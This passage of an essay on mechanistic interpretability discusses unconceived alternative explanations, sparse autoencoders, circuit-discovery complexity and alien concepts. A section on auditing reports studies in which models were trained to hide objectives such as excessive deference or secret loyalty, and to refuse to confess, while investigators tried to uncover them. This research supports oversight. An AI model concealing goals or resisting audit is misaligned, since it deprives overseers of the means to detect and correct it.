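A large drop in performance under the first two tests shows that an explanation is missing something, at least for the inputs tested. The recordings are exact, so the drop can't be due to measurement error, as a discrepancy in astronomy might be. Access therefore gives researchers an advantage, because they can measure how much their explanation misses and lower their confidence accordingly, without waiting for anyone to propose a rival.

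A small unexplained remainder is much harder to interpret. Stanford's main examples are theories that seemed to their authors to explain the important facts. Pangenesis, for instance, left little unexplained that could have led Darwin to suspect he had the causes wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations accurately also find the correct concepts. They created artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, with 20 active at a time on average and some much more common than others. The four types of autoencoder they tested each reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

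That is a poor result for the autoencoders, though someone looking at the 71% would still have known that 29% was missing. An invented example shows that the same thing can happen with no remainder at all. Suppose a layer has two activations, and every picture in the available data is one of three kinds:

| Picture | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 |
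| Blue circle | 0 | 0 |

One researcher proposes that the first activation represents "red" and the second "square". Another proposes that the first represents "red circle" and the second "blue square". Both explanations reproduce every activation exactly, so replacing the activations with the values either explanation gives changes nothing. Both also pass causal scrubbing, because they sort the pictures into the same groups. A proof about the network's accuracy on these three kinds of picture would work equally well with either explanation, and a comparison with random networks would not help choose between them.

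The two explanations still contradict each other. For a red square, the first predicts activations of 1 and 1, and the second predicts 0 and 0. Anyone with access to the network who thought of showing it a red square could find out in seconds which prediction is right.

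## Finding explanations nobody has yet proposed

Someone still has to think of showing the network a red square, and Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Full access may nonetheless help researchers think of explanations as well as test them. They can look for surprising structure in a network before they have any theory of how it works, or program a computer to look for it. But every method of searching assumes something about what there is to find.

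### Inputs that excite one unit

One method is to follow Olah's advice and generate images that strongly activate a neuron. The computer starts with random noise and works out from the weights how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, $a$. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the activation, and repeats this many times:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

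Here $x$ is the image and $\eta$ is a small step size. The researcher doesn't need a list of functions that the neuron might have.

Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how Olah and colleagues used such images to study InceptionV1. The team sorted the neurons in the network's first five convolutional layers into families, such as detectors of lines, colour contrasts and curves. They then traced the weights back from the curve detectors and found that the network builds curves from lines, and lines from simpler patterns. This circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe it.

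The images suggested that the neurons detected curves in general, but the neurons might have been detecting only a few specific curved objects. The researchers had to think of this rival explanation themselves before they could test it. They then tested the neurons with artificial curves and found that changing the colour or fill made no difference to the responses.

The input that excites a unit most is an extreme case and can be misleading. In the small equality network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ together measure the distance between a and b. The unit $h_1$ is most active when a is 3 and b is 1, and half as active for 2 and 1 or for 3 and 2. Someone who saw only the first input could conclude that $h_1$ detects a 3 followed by a 1. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that images that excite a unit most can show convincing structure that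 has little to do with the network's computation.

### Decompositions that assume a kind of part

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without anyone naming a concept in advance, but these may not be the features the network itself uses.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues that this is a mistake. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is committed to the theory that features add linearly and that only a few are active at once. Some designs also keep only the strongest features for each input, which makes sense only if a feature is rarely both weak and important.

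Suppose a film review produces three features at right angles to one another: "film" with a strength of 5, "praise" with 3 and "negation" with 0.5. An autoencoder that keeps only the two strongest will reproduce over 99% of the squared length of the activations, but it will lose the negation that turns the praise into criticism.

Removing these assumptions wouldn't solve the problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite work showing that, in general, no method can separate data into its underlying factors without some assumption about their structure. The result depends on the assumption chosen and can also depend on chance. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained separately on the same model can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces. A subspace may therefore be a safer starting point for a hypothesis than a single feature.

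Methods that decompose the weights rest on similar assumptions. A decomposition can still be very useful, because it gives researchers thousands of parts they wouldn't have thought of one by one. Researchers then have to work out what the parts do together.

### Strategies borrowed from biology

Kästner and Crook recommend studying large networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would break a capacity into simpler functions, look for the part that performs each one, and then try to rebuild the whole from those parts. The results at each stage can change their idea of what the functions are. Researchers studied the curve detectors this way and finished by setting the weights of a similar circuit by hand.

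Surprising failures can also suggest hypotheses. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A standard method for finding the important parts of an image could have highlighted the label, but it could not have explained why the model relied on it. Researchers who studied the network more systematically found neurons that respond to both images and text, which allowed them to explain the mistake and predict others like it.

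The biological approach works best if a network's behaviour divides into functions that separate parts perform. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat even this division as a hypothesis. Researchers should first ask whether a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a pattern across many units is the right thing to study. They should then ask whether the network uses the information they found there, what each part does with it, and how the parts depend on one another. Finally, they should check what stays the same in other conditions or other networks, and use the answer to reconsider what they chose to study.

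An example from neuroscience shows why these questions need different experiments. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so it doesn't show what the silenced region normally does.

The other example comes from mice preparing a movement. Activity in both halves of the brain predicts which movement will follow. Each half might sustain its own activity, the two might hold the same information so that each backs up the other, or they might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half during the delay before the movement, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the delay ended. The results supported a mixture of these possibilities, in which either half can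 maintain the plan and the connection between them lets one restore the other.

This procedure would probably have helped with the permutation networks, because Hu and colleagues tell researchers to state the operation a part performs and test the predictions that follow, and Chughtai and colleagues had not shown in general how the neurons multiplied matrices. It would have helped less with Othello, where the researchers looked in a reasonable place but searched for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "theirs".

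The procedure also doesn't supply new kinds of explanation. Its candidates are all ideas that researchers already have. Hu and colleagues note that neuroscientists moved from single neurons to populations of neurons long ago. Researchers studying artificial vision networks later followed much the same path, despite that precedent.

### Searching every possible circuit

Once researchers have settled on a kind of explanation, a computer can search for examples of it. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard such searches are. Its results are about multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks like the equality network. Transformers contain networks of this type.

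The basic problem is to find a circuit of at most a given size that produces the network's answer by itself. Checking a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but finding one is much harder. A network with 1,000 units contains about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of ten units, and a computer testing a billion sets per second would need about eight million years to try them all.

A large number of candidates doesn't make a search hopeless if there is a shortcut. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe there is no such method. The table gives their results for several searches, where "fast" means that such a method exists:

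| What to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that gives the right answer by itself | NP-complete | Complete for a class thought to be harder |
| A small set of units whose removal changes the answer | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| A small set of units that transfers another input's answer when swapped in | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
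| Units that respond to one set of examples and not to another | Fast | Unknown |
| A working circuit of any size, with one unit that it needs | Fast | Unknown |

The right-hand column is worse because even checking a proposal is difficult. Thirty inputs that can each be 0 or 1 have over a billion combinations.

Adolfi and colleagues found that searching for circuits can still require an unmanageable amount of computation when the network has few layers or when the search is limited to very small circuits.

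There is also no fast way to get a guaranteed approximation to the smallest working circuit, in any of the five senses they considered. One sense requires an answer within a fixed number of units of the smallest size. Another lets researchers get as close to that size as they like by using more computing time. The other three respectively allow the method to give a wrong answer in a few cases, to give one with low probability, and to take too long occasionally.

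These are worst-case results, so trained networks may still have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. They see more promise in converting searches on given inputs into a well-studied logic problem, for which good software already exists, and in relaxing what the search must find.

The last row of the table is an example of a weaker requirement. A circuit that meets it can be found by deleting units one at a time, in any order, until the answer changes, and then restoring the last unit deleted. The resulting circuit works, and it needs that last unit. For 1,000 units this takes at most about 1,000 runs, but many of the remaining units may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which remove components one at a time, mostly find circuits like this.

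The order in which a researcher deletes units can determine which explanation they find. If units A and B can each produce the answer alone, deleting A first leaves B as the circuit, and vice versa. As with the XOR network, neither result reveals the other circuit.

Larger units make the search more manageable, which is why He and colleagues could test every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small. But at the level of single neurons, nobody can expect to rule out unconceived alternatives in a large network by going through every circuit. The argument from access was right that each test takes little computation, but for these problems, the full search still takes a lot.

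### Looking for hidden behaviour

Auditing experiments give some evidence about how well people and AI systems find explanations they weren't given. The experimenters train a language model to have a hidden behaviour or objective, and investigators who don't know what it is try to discover it.

In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's concealed objective. The three teams that had both the model's weights and its training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. The result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference, and four teams are too few to rule out skill or luck as the explanation.

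In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in which an AI system did the investigating. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from fictional documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a stronger method for half of each group.

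The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one other type of tool. At the end it listed ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts for the target and returned all the target's answers. The most successful version gave the target text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and raised the success rate to 58.0%. None of these tools required access to the target's activations.

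Tools that used activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations, the average stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Changing the target's activations to steer it towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

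This is a fairer test of what access to the model's internals adds, because none of the tools gave the investigator the training data. But it covered only a few ready-made uses of that access. For example, the autoencoder tool returned features from 50 general prompts at one layer. A skilled researcher with the weights could design a new experiment after seeing the first results, and a stronger AI system might use the same tools better.

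No investigator in either experiment had the training data without the model's internals, so the separate effect of the data remains unknown. The two kinds of access may also overlap. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple interpretability methods recovered some of what models had learned from documents. In such cases, the weights may help mainly because they reveal what was in the training data.

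Petri, one of the tools, also shows how a list of starting ideas can limit a search. It is an automated auditing system that turns written instructions into test conversations, and its standard instructions mostly describe situations in which a model could commit serious sabotage. With Petri's results, the investigator found excessive deference in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

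Even a tool that turns up the right evidence may not lead to the right idea. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced informative results without improving the investigator's success. The investigator sometimes used the tool too little or couldn't tell useful results from noise. In other cases, it had the relevant evidence but didn't come up with the right hypothesis, just as Darwin knew that children resemble their parents but didn't find the right explanation.

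One way to escape Stanford's problem is a reliable search. Auditing experiments can measure how reliable a search is, and so far the results aren't very reassuring. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. An audit that found nothing would then lower the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour from 50% to only about 30%. Even this estimate is generous, because the investigator in the experiment had ten guesses.

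It is hard to know how well these results apply outside the experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much a tool helps an AI system predict a model's behaviour, notes that results can depend heavily on how the experimenters implanted the behaviour. A tool that finds implanted behaviours also may not find ones that arose naturally.

The researchers also had to think of the behaviours in these experiments before they could train them in. An investigator can therefore succeed by guessing what kinds of behaviour worry AI researchers. That is probably easier than finding a kind of algorithm nobody has described, so the success rates may be higher than they would be for the problem Stanford has in mind.

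### Whether there is an explanation to find

These searches are worthwhile only if networks have explanations that people can find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks that handle new data well already contain explanations, in the form of learned variables and the computations that use them. On this view, researchers try to extract those explanations, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the network's activations at every layer as well as its outputs.

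Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt Putnam's defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true. They first apply this argument to the networks, which they think could hardly predict so much unless their internal variables corresponded to things in the world. They then apply it to the researchers' explanations, arguing that it would be a strange coincidence if an explanation that correctly predicted the activations at each layer and survived interventions weren't close to the network's own.

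The first step is plausible for networks that learn a general rule, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network may also memorise answers or rely on rules of thumb. The second step is weaker, because wrong explanations have passed demanding tests. The Othello researchers changed the network's moves as they had predicted, even though they were looking for the wrong variable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the network's own explanation is unique. This is hard to reconcile with the many explanations of the XOR networks, unless stricter tests would eliminate all but one.

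Even if every network has exactly one correct explanation, people may not have thought of it. Heredity also had a correct explanation when Darwin attributed it to gemmules, but he had not thought of it.

### Concepts that people might not grasp

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider a more serious obstacle, which they call alien concepts. A network may use concepts that people don't have, and some of these might be impossible to translate into anything a person could understand. If a network depends heavily on them, there may be an explanation that no human will ever propose.

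Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite view the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand all the important behaviour of intelligent systems of a certain class, given enough time and good tools. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability needs at least the weak form to be true, but they present it as a conjecture, without arguing for it. They also leave open how to define the class.

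One reason for optimism is that people and networks may end up with similar concepts. InceptionV1, for instance, learned to detect fur and car windows although it was trained only to classify whole images. Some researchers think networks converge on the same concepts as they get better at prediction, because they all learn about the same world. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite evidence that networks and people currently use different concepts, and nobody knows how large a network must be for the differences to disappear.

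People could also learn concepts that they don't yet share with networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this with the way any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The comparison has an important weakness, because a simulation can take unlimited time and memory, which people don't have.

They therefore suggest that an explanation should be relatively short, for example by growing more slowly than the number of parameters. That condition isn't strict enough. For a network with a trillion parameters, an explanation as long as the square root of that number would have a million symbols, about the length of two or three novels. An explanation as long as the number of parameters divided by its base-2 logarithm would also grow more slowly than the network, but it would have about 25 billion symbols, more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

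The philosopher Florian Boge raises a related worry, that researchers may lack the concepts they need to describe AI systems. Kästner and Crook reply that scientists form new concepts all the time, and that the history of the life sciences shows how well people can learn to describe unfamiliar things. Like Olah, they also point to the advantages that full access gives AI researchers over people who study brains.

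The small arithmetic networks support this reply, since researchers eventually used familiar mathematics to describe even the algorithms they had at first missed. But we can't infer from these examples how common alien concepts are, because an explanation that no human could understand would never have appeared in the literature.

Kästner and Crook's reply is also about what people can eventually understand, but Stanford's problem arises when nobody has formed the right concept yet, even if someone eventually could. The permutation networks that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain may need only more work with the same ideas, or a concept that nobody has thought of.
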